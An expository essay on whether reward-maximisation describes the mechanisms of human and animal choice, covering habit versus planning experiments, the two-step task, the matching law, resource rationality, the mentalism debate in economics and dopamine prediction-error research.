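Economists have long defended optimisation descriptions against the complaint that nobody makes the calculations. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that he plays "as if he knew the complicated mathematical formulas" for the best angles. Friedman was confident of this because a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert, not because he thought players do the mathematics. An essay on the website Evonomics objects that the analogy reveals nothing about billiard players.

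That is a little unfair, since the hypothesis does predict where the balls will go. But it works because years of practice and lost games weed out people who aim badly. Pension choices have no comparable filter, because most people choose once or twice and don't learn the result for decades. The hypothesis also doesn't help predict how an expert will fail. On a table with a slower cloth, a player who really worked from formulas could put in a new figure for friction and play well at once. A player who had learned by practice would probably hit the first few shots too softly.

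Evolutionary explanations leave a similar gap. In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. One answer is that warblers eat insects, so those that stayed for the winter would have starved. Another is that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold wind from the north then set it off. Both can be true, and the bird needn't know about winter. But only the second answer gives a biologist reason to expect that a warbler kept under bright lamps would get ready later. Similarly, natural selection might explain why people are good at collecting reward without explaining how they do it.

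### What a mechanism predicts

Suppose a shop has two adding machines. One carries digits, like Marr's register, and the other counts upwards one unit at a time. Both show 85 for 47 + 38, and they agree on every other sum as long as they work. The counting machine takes 38 steps for this sum, while the carrying machine takes one step for each column. If the part that carries from units to tens breaks, the carrying machine shows 75. If the counting machine starts to miss every tenth step, it shows 82. A repairer who knew both designs and saw the answer 75 could make a good guess about which part had failed.

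A mechanistic account of human choice should be useful in the same way. It should help predict how long people take to choose, which choices a brain injury will impair, what happens when an experimenter alters one part of the process, and which mistakes people make in new situations.

Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025) point out in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* that optimal behaviour does not reveal which mechanism produced it. An animal deciding whether to chase some prey could work out what immediate meal would be worth as much to it as the chase, or it could compare the food per minute from the chase with the food per minute from its surroundings as a whole. It would take and refuse the same prey with either method, provided it used the method accurately.

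### Habit and planning

The pair of mechanisms that psychologists have studied most is what reinforcement learning researchers call model-based and model-free control. If a rat presses a lever for food pellets under model-based control, it is planning. It has a world model in which pressing brings pellets, and it presses because it wants pellets now. Under model-free control, past rewards have left the rat with a high stored value for pressing, which it uses without any thought of pellets. Psychologists define a habit slightly differently, as a link, strengthened by reward, between a situation and a response, but they often treat habits as model-free.

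While the rat is hungry and the pellets are good, planning and habit both make it press the lever. To tell them apart, an experimenter can use outcome devaluation. Away from the lever, the experimenter feeds the rat pellets until it is full, or makes it ill after eating them. The rat then goes back to the lever, but no pellets come during the test, so it can't learn from the test that pressing leads to pellets it no longer wants. A planning rat should immediately press less, and a rat acting from habit should keep pressing.

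Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the lever food and the others an aversion to the free food. The first group pressed less than the second. Recent illness alone would not explain this difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must therefore have known something about which food the lever brought.

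Dickinson and his colleagues also found that rats with much longer training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. But according to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a 2019 review, many experiments found that actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* reports that, in mice, the effect of the amount of training on sensitivity to devaluation differed between actions. The same animal may therefore control different actions in different ways.

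Researchers have had more trouble producing the change in people. By 2018 only one experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had done it by lengthening the training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five more attempts, all of which failed. In one, students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist to see whether the students would keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

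Two of the attempts closely followed Tricomi's design. Participants pressed keys for M&Ms or a salty snack, for one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. In one version, the three-day group had pressed about 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900. Devaluing the snack this way affected both groups' pressing to much the same degree. The results were about four times as probable if extra training made no difference to this effect as if it did. In the other version, the averages were about 11,400 and 2,100 presses, and the result was similar. The three-day group in that version agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", so the action may have come to feel automatic while still depending on what they wanted.

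Two later teams repeated the snack experiment and again found no effect of extra training. Most participants in both groups had not adjusted their pressing at all, and the teams suggested that a single day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they could save it for later. In their own version, participants earned money, and after training one of the two outcomes lost them money instead. Among 107 students, extra training still made no difference, and most responded in a way that suggested planning. Those who kept pressing for the loss were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the earlier snack data, too, people were more likely to keep pressing if the devaluation had worked less well on them.

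An experimenter who wrongly assumes that a full person no longer wants M&Ms will mistake planned behaviour for a habit. The experimenter can use the test to identify the mechanism only if they are right about what the person wants, and the same difficulty arose earlier in inferring rewards from behaviour.

Even so, there is evidence that people form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved the training to a game on people's phones and found that longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also cite experiments in which people fell back on a practised response when they had to answer quickly, but not when they had longer to prepare. Planning may usually override habit when people have enough time. De Wit and colleagues had also applied time pressure by showing each image for only 800 milliseconds,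 but participants still almost never pressed for the snack they no longer wanted. Perhaps 800 milliseconds was long enough to plan such a simple action.

In the phone study, model-free learning was also associated with continued sensitivity to devaluation, whereas on the usual view it should have been associated with habit. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason to be careful about treating "habit" and "model-free" as names for the same mechanism.

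### The two-step task

Researchers often measure model-free and model-based control with the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. Suppose a player chooses between two magic carpets. One flies to the red mountain 70 per cent of the time and to the blue mountain 30 per cent of the time, and the other does the reverse. On the mountain the player makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. As *Active inference and the two-step task* explains, the chances of reward drift over time, so the player has to keep learning.

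The informative trials are those on which a carpet goes to its less usual mountain. Suppose the player takes the carpet that usually goes to the red mountain, lands on the blue mountain and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to take the same carpet again, because taking it led to a reward. A planner becomes more likely to switch, because the other carpet is more likely to go to the blue mountain.

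| Where the carpet went | Result | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mountain | Reward | Stay | Stay |
| Usual mountain | No reward | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual mountain | Reward | Stay | Switch |
| Unusual mountain | No reward | Switch | Stay |

In the early experiments, people's choices showed a mixture of the two patterns, and researchers concluded that people use both mechanisms. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged this by giving participants a story about magic carpets that covered every part of the task. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* summarises their finding that people with the full story relied mainly on planning. The apparent model-free behaviour in earlier experiments most likely came from people who had misunderstood the task. Someone who plans with a wrong model of the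 task can make choices that look like a mixture of planning and habit.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. Using simulations, *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) found that model-free strategies can look like planning. A player might learn the rule "after a win on the blue mountain, take the second carpet" and follow it without considering where the carpets fly. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that fairly small changes to the design can make purely model-free learners produce the pattern usually taken as evidence of planning. The original task also gave people little incentive to plan, according to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, so someone who didn't plan may have been able to but found it not worth the effort.

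A score on the task is therefore weak evidence of mechanism by itself. The experiment with fuller instructions is stronger evidence because it changed what people knew about the carpets, and their choices changed with it. That would be surprising if they were just repeating choices that had been rewarded.

### Matching when one could maximise

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that pigeons pecking at two keys divided their pecks in proportion to the food they had got from each. This became known as the matching law:

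N(A) / [N(A) + N(B)] = I(A) / [I(A) + I(B)]

Here N is the number of times the animal has chosen an option and I is the total reward it has obtained from it. It follows that every option in use yields the same average reward per choice. *Behavior, Reinforcement and Utility* points out that equalising these averages does not generally maximise reward.

Suppose a woman has lunch every day at either a curry house (A) or a sandwich shop (B). She loves curry but tires of it, so lunch at A is worth 8 − 6x, where x is the share of her recent lunches eaten there. Lunch at B is always worth 4.

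| Share of lunches at A | Worth of a curry | Worth of a sandwich | Average lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |

If she keeps shifting towards whichever lunch has lately been better, she will choose curry more often until x reaches 2/3, where the two are equally good. She is then matching, since two-thirds of her lunches and two-thirds of her enjoyment come from curry. But her average is 4.00, the same as if she never ate curry. She would do best at x = 1/3, with an average of 4.67. Stopping there is hard because a curry is still worth 2 more than a sandwich. However, each extra curry makes all the others slightly less enjoyable, and at x = 1/3 that loss cancels the gain.

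Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, prove that a learner ends up matching if it tries to maximise its average reward but ignores how its own past choices affect what the options pay. For the woman at lunch, the average is x(8 − 6x) + 4(1 − x), and its rate of change as x rises is

[(8 − 6x) − 4] + [−6x]

The left bracket is what she gains by replacing a sandwich with a curry. The right bracket is what she loses because curry becomes less enjoyable. At the maximum the two add up to zero, which gives x = 1/3. If she ignores the loss, she stops when the gain alone is zero, at x = 2/3. The proof holds for any number of options and does not depend on the details of the learning procedure.

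One common type of learner that matches in this way has one component that estimates value and another that holds the policy. In Sakai and Fukai's simulations, a learner that chose by comparing its estimates of each option's value did not settle on matching. So if an animal matches when it could earn more by choosing differently, its behaviour is some evidence about how it learns, although several procedures remain possible.

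Whether such a learner reaches the maximum can depend on what it remembers. In one of Sakai and Fukai's tasks, option 1 always gives a reward after option 2 and never after itself. Option 2 gives a reward 20 per cent of the time after option 1 and 40 per cent of the time after itself. A learner that ignores its last choice ends up matching, which yields 0.25 rewards per choice, although it could get up to 0.45 without that memory. Alternating between the options yields 0.6, and the procedure that led to matching can find this pattern if the learner takes its previous choice into account. A person who matches may therefore be trying to maximise with too little information.

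### Errors that are optimal under limits

Some apparent errors may not be errors, because people have little time, limited memory and noisy brains, and the best policy for them may differ from the best policy for a perfect calculator. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes rational analysis as an attempt to understand behaviour as an optimal response to the environment under resource constraints. Psychologists use the term resource rationality when the constraints are limits on the person's own thinking.

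People choosing between gambles act as if they compress large amounts, so that the step from 0.8 to 0.9 counts for less than the step from 0.1 to 0.2. Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, in *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, worked out which distortion would earn the most for someone whose comparisons are noisy. They found that a chooser should use the true figures if there is no noise, but should otherwise compress both amounts and probabilities. Suppose two amounts are 0.04 and 0.09, and the chooser works with their square roots, 0.2 and 0.3. The gap doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, so random noise is less likely to reverse the choice. Compression also narrows the gaps between large amounts, which causes some mistakes, but on balance the noisy chooser earns more.

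Real people usually distort probabilities in a different way, giving too much weight to small ones and too little to large ones. Maximising reward under noise did not reproduce this pattern until Juechems and colleagues added a second aim, reducing uncertainty about the outcome. This addition seems similar to the regret that economists add to explain Allais's choices, but it led to a new prediction that the pattern should change when the outcome is certain. They tested this with 200 people. One group received whatever their chosen gambles happened to pay, and the other always received the gamble's average payout. As predicted, the usual distortion was a better fit for the first group, and simple compression was a better fit for the second.

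People and animals often prefer a small reward soon to a larger one later, but choose the larger one when both are delayed by the same extra time. Sutlief and colleagues show that this switch can maximise reward per unit of time. Many researchers have called it irrational because a learner with a constant discount factor γ would never switch. For such a learner, the extra wait shrinks both values in the same proportion.

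Suppose an animal faces the same choice over and over, with 10 seconds between finishing one round and starting the next. It can have 4 pellets after 2 seconds, which makes 4 pellets every 12 seconds, or 0.33 a second. Or it can have 6 pellets after 10 seconds, which makes 6 every 20 seconds, or 0.30 a second. The smaller reward gives more food over time. If both rewards take 10 seconds longer, the rates become 4/22, or 0.18, and 6/30, or 0.20, so the larger reward gives more.

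In general, the immediate reward that would be worth as much as a pursuit is

value = (r − ρT_in) / (1 + T_in/T_out)

where r is the pursuit's reward, T_in is the time it takes, T_out is the average time spent outside it each round, and ρ is the rate of reward during that outside time. The term ρT_in is the reward the animal misses while it is busy. If it earns nothing outside the pursuit, ρ is 0 and value falls with delay along a hyperbola, the curve that researchers had often taken as a sign of irrationality. Waiting 10 seconds for 6 pellets is then worth 6 / (1 + 10/10), or 3 pellets at once.

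Sutlief and colleagues used this optimum to re-examine the remaining errors. Animals are nearly optimal when they decide whether to accept or refuse a single offer, but they are too impatient when they choose between two. Sutlief and colleagues propose that animals give too little weight to the time outside a pursuit, T_out, which could explain both results. If there are 30 seconds between rounds, the 6 pellets earn 6/40, or 0.15 a second, and the 4 pellets earn only 4/32, or 0.125. An animal that treats the 30 seconds as 10 will still choose the 4 pellets. It will still accept or refuse single offers correctly, provided it has the right figure for ρ, because T_out appears only in the denominator of the formula and so affects the size of the value but not whether it is above zero.

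Other psychologists distrust explanations that turn apparent errors into optimal behaviour. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis compared many of them to "just-so stories". They mainly criticised Bayesian models, which describe people as optimally combining prior beliefs with new evidence. They argued that a modeller who can adjust the prior beliefs, the costs of mistakes and the limits on processing can make almost any result look optimal. They also complained that modellers seldom check whether a cruder, non-optimal model would fit as well.

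Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what the models are for. Researchers can use the optimal solution to work out what assumptions and information might lie behind people's judgements, without having to believe that people are optimal. A single experiment can refute a particular model but not the whole framework.

This reply is convincing when researchers can check a model's assumptions separately. In an experiment on waiting, the experimenter sets the time between rounds, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the theory. Juechems and colleagues estimated the amount of noise from people's choices, which leaves more freedom to fit the data, although their test with certain payouts could have contradicted their account. Even so, neither result shows that people calculate reward rates or measure uncertainty in their heads. Adding limits makes an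 optimisation description more realistic, but researchers still have to find the process that works within those limits.

### Whether preferences are real states

Economists disagree about whether "preference" refers to anything inside a person. Behaviourists hold that preferences and beliefs merely redescribe patterns of choice, while mentalists hold that they are real states that help cause those choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism by comparing economics to physics. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories require them, even though nobody observes one directly. Likewise, the best theories of economic choice require states that play the role of preferences and beliefs. If economics is a normal science, economists should treat these states as real, at least provisionally, unless they have independent reasons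 to doubt the theories.

Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when only the medium and the small are left. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness against taking the biggest, or may have complicated preferences about apples in particular company. Both explanations can fit the same choices, so a behaviourist has to treat them as equivalent. A mentalist can ask the guest, or look for other situations where the two explanations predict different behaviour.

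Dietrich and List reject what they call the "maximization dogma", the idea that an economic theory should always describe people as maximising some quantity. They do not conclude that people maximise anything. Preferences could be real even in someone who takes the first option that is good enough, as in Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing.

Their argument is weakest where it appeals to the best theories. A follower of Friedman can say that utility theory is best only at predicting choices, and that this gives no reason to think its parts are real. The devaluation experiments raise a further difficulty, because the same pattern of choice can come from different internal states. A planning rat and a rat with a habit may both choose the lever every time, but only the planning rat presses because it wants pellets.

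Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, attacks the mentalist position. Dietrich and List do not want to tie preferences to particular brain parts, so they identify preferences largely by their role. Clarke imagines a woman, Eve, whose utility is 100 for hearing Aerosmith and 80 for hearing Beyoncé. A mentalist might claim that Eve's circumstances, such as the friends she has had, determine these utilities, which in turn determine her choices. This seems to add a step that a behaviourist would leave out.

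Clarke argues that the extra step may add nothing. Eve's circumstances can affect her choices only through some state of her brain. We can therefore group all the brain states that occur in circumstances where the theory gives Aerosmith a utility of 100, however different they are, and call the group "a utility of 100". The mentalist's claim is then true whenever the behaviourist's claim about circumstances and choices is true. To avoid this, the mentalist has to restrict what counts as a genuine state, for example by requiring it to be in one region of the brain. But that is the kind of risky claim about the brain that Dietrich and List wanted to avoid.

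Clarke also objects that if utilities are genuine variables, it must be possible in principle to set them differently. Someone could then intervene on a shopper so that she preferred 100 apples to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to none, none to 1, and 1 to 99. Clarke doubts that anyone is so malleable. This objection seems weaker, because a real variable can have a limited range, as a thermostat's setting does. The mentalist needs a person's utilities to be changeable, but not to every possible value.

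The charge of emptiness is harder to answer without looking at the brain. Clarke accepts that experiments by the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher are relevant. They are meant to show that, for each option, a small group of neurons drives the inclination to choose it. If Eve's brain works like this, stimulating the neurons for Beyoncé should make her choose Beyoncé over Aerosmith, even though her friends, her past and the songs on offer are unchanged. A complete record of how her circumstances had affected her choices would give no reason to expect that.

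## Dopamine and learning from reward in the brain

If reward signals shape what people do, something in the brain has to carry those signals, and later behaviour has to depend on them. Neuroscientists have mostly looked for them in neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that passes signals between brain cells. They have focused on dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which are few but have fibres that reach the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions. By the 1990s there was already evidence that these neurons might carry reward signals. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects, and animals learn more slowly to press a bar for food when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors.

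### Juice, a light and missing juice

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, described recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. When a small light came on, a monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons fired their burst at the light and no longer at the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired below their background rate when the juice should have come. This dip came more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to trigger it, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due.

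The pattern matches the error term in the learning rule. Suppose the juice is worth 1:

| Event | Predicted | Received | Error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 0 | 1 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice, after training | 1 | 0 | −1 | Dip |

The burst at the light also fits the rule. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so its prediction jumps from about 0 to about 1 when it does, and under the rule, that jump is an error.

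Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons responded in these ways. They also fired when the monkey touched a small piece of apple, but not when it felt a puff of air on the hand. Schultz and colleagues noted that the burst is much the same for apple and juice, so an animal that relied on it alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Other parts of the brain presumably identify the reward.

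For the rule to produce a dip at the right moment, their model also had to give each moment after the light its own adjustable prediction. They admitted that virtually nothing was known about how a brain might do this, and later critics of the theory concentrated on this assumption.

The size of the burst depends on the juice's value to the monkey as well as its volume. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers estimated monkeys' utility functions from their choices between certain and risky amounts of juice. Getting 0.15 millilitres more than the average of a gamble produced a larger burst where the utility curve was steep than where it was flat. This gives some support to Dietrich and List's view that preferences are real states, because the utilities inferred from choices also predicted the size of the dopamine burst. Schultz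 adds that the monkeys' choices satisfied completeness, transitivity and continuity, but he doesn't list independence, the axiom that the common Allais choices violate.

### Adding an artificial burst

The recordings show that bursts accompany learning. To show that they cause it, an experimenter has to change the burst without changing the reward. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues did this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013), using an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a sound brings sugar water. Then the sound and a flashing light come on together, followed by the same sugar water. When the light later comes on alone, the rat shows little interest in it, even though sugar water followed it every time before. According to the learning rule, the sound already predicted all of the sugar water, so there was no error and the rat learned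 nothing about the light.

Steinberg and colleagues then used a laser to supply the missing error. Their rats were genetically modified so that their dopamine neurons fired in response to laser light from an optical fibre. While the sound and flashing light were on together, each delivery of sugar water came with a one-second train of laser pulses. One comparison group got the pulses between trials instead. Another got them with the sugar water but had ordinary neurons, which did not respond to the laser.

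A day later the rats saw the flashing light with no sugar water and no laser. The first time it appeared, the rats whose neurons had fired with the sugar water spent more time at the delivery port than either comparison group. Averaged over all three appearances, the difference was only a trend (p = 0.055). It is reasonable to focus on the first appearance, because during later ones the rats also learn that the light no longer comes with sugar water, but behaviour during one appearance is limited evidence for a causal claim.

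Their other experiments gave clearer results. Rats that had learned to expect sugar water after a sound then got plain water or nothing, which normally makes rats lose interest. They kept coming to the port for longer if the laser made their dopamine neurons fire when the sugar water was due. Among the rats that got nothing, the difference persisted the next day without the laser. The pulses did not keep the rats' interest at its old level, perhaps because they did not fully cancel the natural dip in dopamine firing.

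Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the pulses simply made the sugar water more enjoyable. They paired the pulses with one of two flavours that rats liked equally, and the rats' preferences did not change.

Schultz also cites evidence that bursts are necessary for some learning. Mice whose dopamine neurons lack a particular receptor and fire fewer bursts learn poorly when they have to work for a reward or choose the right arm of a maze, but their spatial memory and recognition of novelty are normal. Because these mice have the defect all their lives, studying them can't show which bursts matter.

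What rats learn from an artificial burst is less certain. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned which events followed which, with and without reward. The rats associated the earlier cues with whatever came next, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. Steinberg's rats may therefore have gone to the port because the light made them think of sugar water, not because the light had acquired a value of its own.

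### Drugs that alter dopamine in people

Researchers have used drugs to alter dopamine signalling in healthy volunteers, because they can't put optical fibres into them. Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006), in *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, gave 13 people L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, 13 people haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, and 13 people a placebo. All of them chose repeatedly between pairs of abstract symbols. In one pair, one symbol paid £1 on 80 per cent of trials and the other on 20 per cent. In another pair, the symbols took £1 away with the same probabilities.

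The L-DOPA group won £66.7 on average and the haloperidol group won £61.0. Their losses, £26.7 and £28.9, did not differ significantly, so the drugs seemed to affect learning from gains but not from losses.

Brain scans supported this interpretation. After wins and disappointments, activity in the striatum followed the prediction error, and it varied more under L-DOPA than under haloperidol. Pessiglione and colleagues used the size of this variation to estimate the effective value of a £1 win under each drug. Relative to £1 on placebo, it was about £1.29 on L-DOPA and £0.71 on haloperidol. When they put these values into a standard learning model and kept everything else the same, it produced learning curves close to the real ones.

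Later results have been less encouraging. *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* gave 31 men placebo, L-DOPA and haloperidol on different occasions, and found little credible evidence that L-DOPA improved learning from gains or altered the error signal. The doses were higher than in 2006, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* also found no effect of the drugs on the error signal in 31 people, and cites a study of 65 people that found none for L-DOPA. *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* notes that the 2006 study had small groups of 13, and that the scans showed a difference only between the two drugs, not between L-DOPA and placebo. In its own sample of young men, L-DOPA weakened the striatum's response to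 better-than-predicted outcomes.

Haloperidol is also poorly suited to this purpose. In the study of 31 men, both drugs lowered the decision threshold, the amount of evidence a person gathers before choosing. That would be strange if one drug raised dopamine signalling and the other lowered it. A likely explanation is that a low dose of haloperidol mainly blocks the receptors through which dopamine neurons limit their own output, so they release more dopamine.

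If dopamine makes people settle on an option sooner, a drug that alters dopamine can change their choices without changing what they have learned. Pessiglione and colleagues found no effect on response times, which counts against that explanation of their result. Even so, drug experiments on people are much weaker evidence than the experiments on rats. The case for people depends heavily on recordings, which Schultz says show that human dopamine responses resemble those of monkeys and rodents.

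### Looking back for the cause

In the prediction-error account, learning runs forward from a cue to the reward that follows it. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that learning starts from the reward and works backwards. In their account, when something important happens, the brain identifies which events came before it more often than chance would explain. Dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

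Suppose a mouse hears 30 tones and gets 20 drops of sugar water, 18 of them just after a tone. The backward probability, the share of drops that followed a tone, is 18/20 = 0.9, and the forward probability, the share of tones followed by a drop, is 18/30 = 0.6. The mouse can get the forward probability by multiplying the backward one by the ratio of drops to tones: 0.9 × 20/30 = 0.6. So an animal that learns by looking back can predict rewards, and in most experiments the two theories imply similar dopamine responses. For example, Jeong and colleagues' algorithm reproduces blocking.

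They therefore designed eleven tests for which the theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors had been strongest. In the simplest test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the first drops should cause the largest response, because the mouse has no reason to expect them. The response should then shrink a little as the mouse learns that sugar water comes in this place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse and then levelled off. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the increase was not due to them slowly discovering that they liked sugar water.

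In another test, mice learned that sugar water came 3 seconds after a tone, and then the experimenters permanently lengthened the wait to 9 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the tone's value should fall from 0.73 to 0.39, and the dopamine response to the tone should shrink with it. The mice soon learned to lick later, but their dopamine response did not change significantly.

When the sugar water stopped, the mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the tone still triggered dopamine release. This fits the backward account, because without new rewards the brain has no occasion to look back at what came before them, so the old association stays unchanged. In another test, sugar water still followed each tone, but extra drops also came at random. Many drops now had no tone before them, and the dopamine response to the tone declined faster than it had when the sugar water stopped.

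The most direct test gave mice two cues in sequence, followed by sugar water. The experimenters suppressed dopamine release from the time of the second cue until the reward. Under a standard prediction-error model, the mice would then have learned nothing useful about the first cue, but every mouse learned the task.

These results seem to damage the 1997 model more than the general idea of prediction errors. Jeong and colleagues accept this, since their own algorithm includes errors about how often events occur. They also concede that a different assumption about how animals divide up time might save the older theory, because nothing limits what its defenders can assume. Similarly, an economist could always explain the Allais choices by assuming more regret.

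### Errors about actions and neutral events

Some dopamine signals may involve errors unrelated to reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* studied mice learning to make different choices after different sounds. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine activity during movement matched the difference between what a mouse did and what its past behaviour predicted. If a mouse that usually goes right after a certain sound goes left instead, the error is large, and the mouse becomes slightly more likely to go left the next time it hears that sound, even if going left wasn't rewarded.

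An animal that learned only from action prediction errors could not learn to get rewards, since it would repeat whatever it did first. Experiments and simulations in the same study suggest that reward prediction errors first make the successful action more likely, and action prediction errors then make it stable. A parent who has got up for the baby on a hundred nights may therefore get up partly because doing so brought relief before and partly because of the repetition.

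Rats also learn about events that have never brought them a reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) used sensory preconditioning. A rat might first learn, with no reward, that a tone comes before a light. It then learns that the light brings food, and finally hears the tone alone. If the tone makes it look for food, it must have put the two facts together. Costa and colleagues found that dopamine release in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward. In the final test, release in the nucleus accumbens reflected the value the rats had inferred.

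Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that dopamine neurons that carry the usual prediction-error signal also respond to cues whose value a rat can only infer. The prediction in the learning rule can apparently come from a world model, which undermines the idea that dopamine serves model-free habit learning while another system handles planning.

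Dopamine also has a role in movement. Besides the fast bursts, Schultz lists slower changes that accompany movement and general arousal, and a background level that enables movement. He argues that one chemical can have several roles, and that these other roles aren't evidence against the bursts being a learning signal. That is fair, but because of these other roles, studies of drugs or diseases that alter dopamine everywhere can't isolate its effect on learning.

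### How much the prediction-error account can absorb

In 2013, researchers found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Some took these ramps as a sign of motivation, since a fully expected reward should cause no prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) write in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that a small change to prediction-error theory can explain the ramps.

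Suppose a rat is two steps from food worth 1, and γ is 0.9. If it values the successive positions at 0.81, 0.9 and 1, each error is zero, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If its sense of its distance from the food is distorted, so that it values the positions at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the errors grow as it gets closer, from (0.9 × 0.5) − 0.25 = 0.2 to (0.9 × 1) − 0.5 = 0.4.

Defenders have extended the theory in other ways, for instance by proposing that different dopamine neurons carry errors about different kinds of reward, which would explain why some respond when one food replaces another of equal value. Dudhabhate and Costa accept such extensions, and call the basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience. They see learning without any reward as a more serious problem, because the theory defines its errors in terms of value. They think the field is probably moving towards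 a new paradigm, in which researchers will either greatly improve the standard theory or abandon it. Costa also led the 2025 experiment on neutral cues, so he is not an impartial judge. No experiment has settled the dispute so far.

The claim that reward signals shape behaviour doesn't depend on which theory of dopamine is right. The rival theories accept that dopamine affects learning, and mostly disagree about what the animal learns. When Steinberg and colleagues changed a brief event in rats' brains, the rats behaved differently the next day. It is much harder to defend the broader claim that animals learn everything they do from reward. Dudhabhate and Costa describe experiments by the psychologist Edward Tolman and others in which animals exploring freely, with no reward, learned things that guided their behaviour later. Those experiments predate the dopamine recordings by decades. The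 recent work on neutral cues suggests that dopamine may be involved in that kind of learning too.

### From a learning signal to maximisation

Schultz (2024) proposes that dopamine errors not only support learning but also drive animals, and probably people, towards the best rewards they can get. Suppose a man is used to pastries worth 5 to him, and a new bakery sells one worth 7. The pastry is worth 2 more than he predicted, so his dopamine neurons fire a burst, which raises his prediction. After several visits he predicts 7, and the same pastry produces no burst. To get another burst as large as the first, he needs a pastry worth 9. The cycle repeats each time he finds a better pastry and stops when he can't find one.

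If the good bakery closes and the man has to eat pastries worth 4, his dopamine neurons fire less and his prediction falls. A pastry worth 6 can then produce a burst of firing, and his prediction starts to rise again. Schultz contrasts this with a system that corrects errors around a fixed setting, as a thermostat does. The man's setting rises with his success, which Schultz thinks may help explain why people adapt to higher incomes and soon want more.

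Until the man predicts 7, this is only an account of learning. Once his predictions are correct, nothing in the rule gives him a reason to look for another bakery. To explain maximisation, Schultz adds that the bursts themselves attract animals, so an animal will search for better rewards to keep getting them. His evidence is that monkeys and rodents repeat actions that lead to artificial stimulation of their dopamine neurons. But they would also repeat those actions if bursts merely strengthened whatever action came before them, as in Thorndike's law of effect, without the animal seeking anything. Schultz acknowledges that nobody has tested whether people will stimulate their own dopamine neurons.

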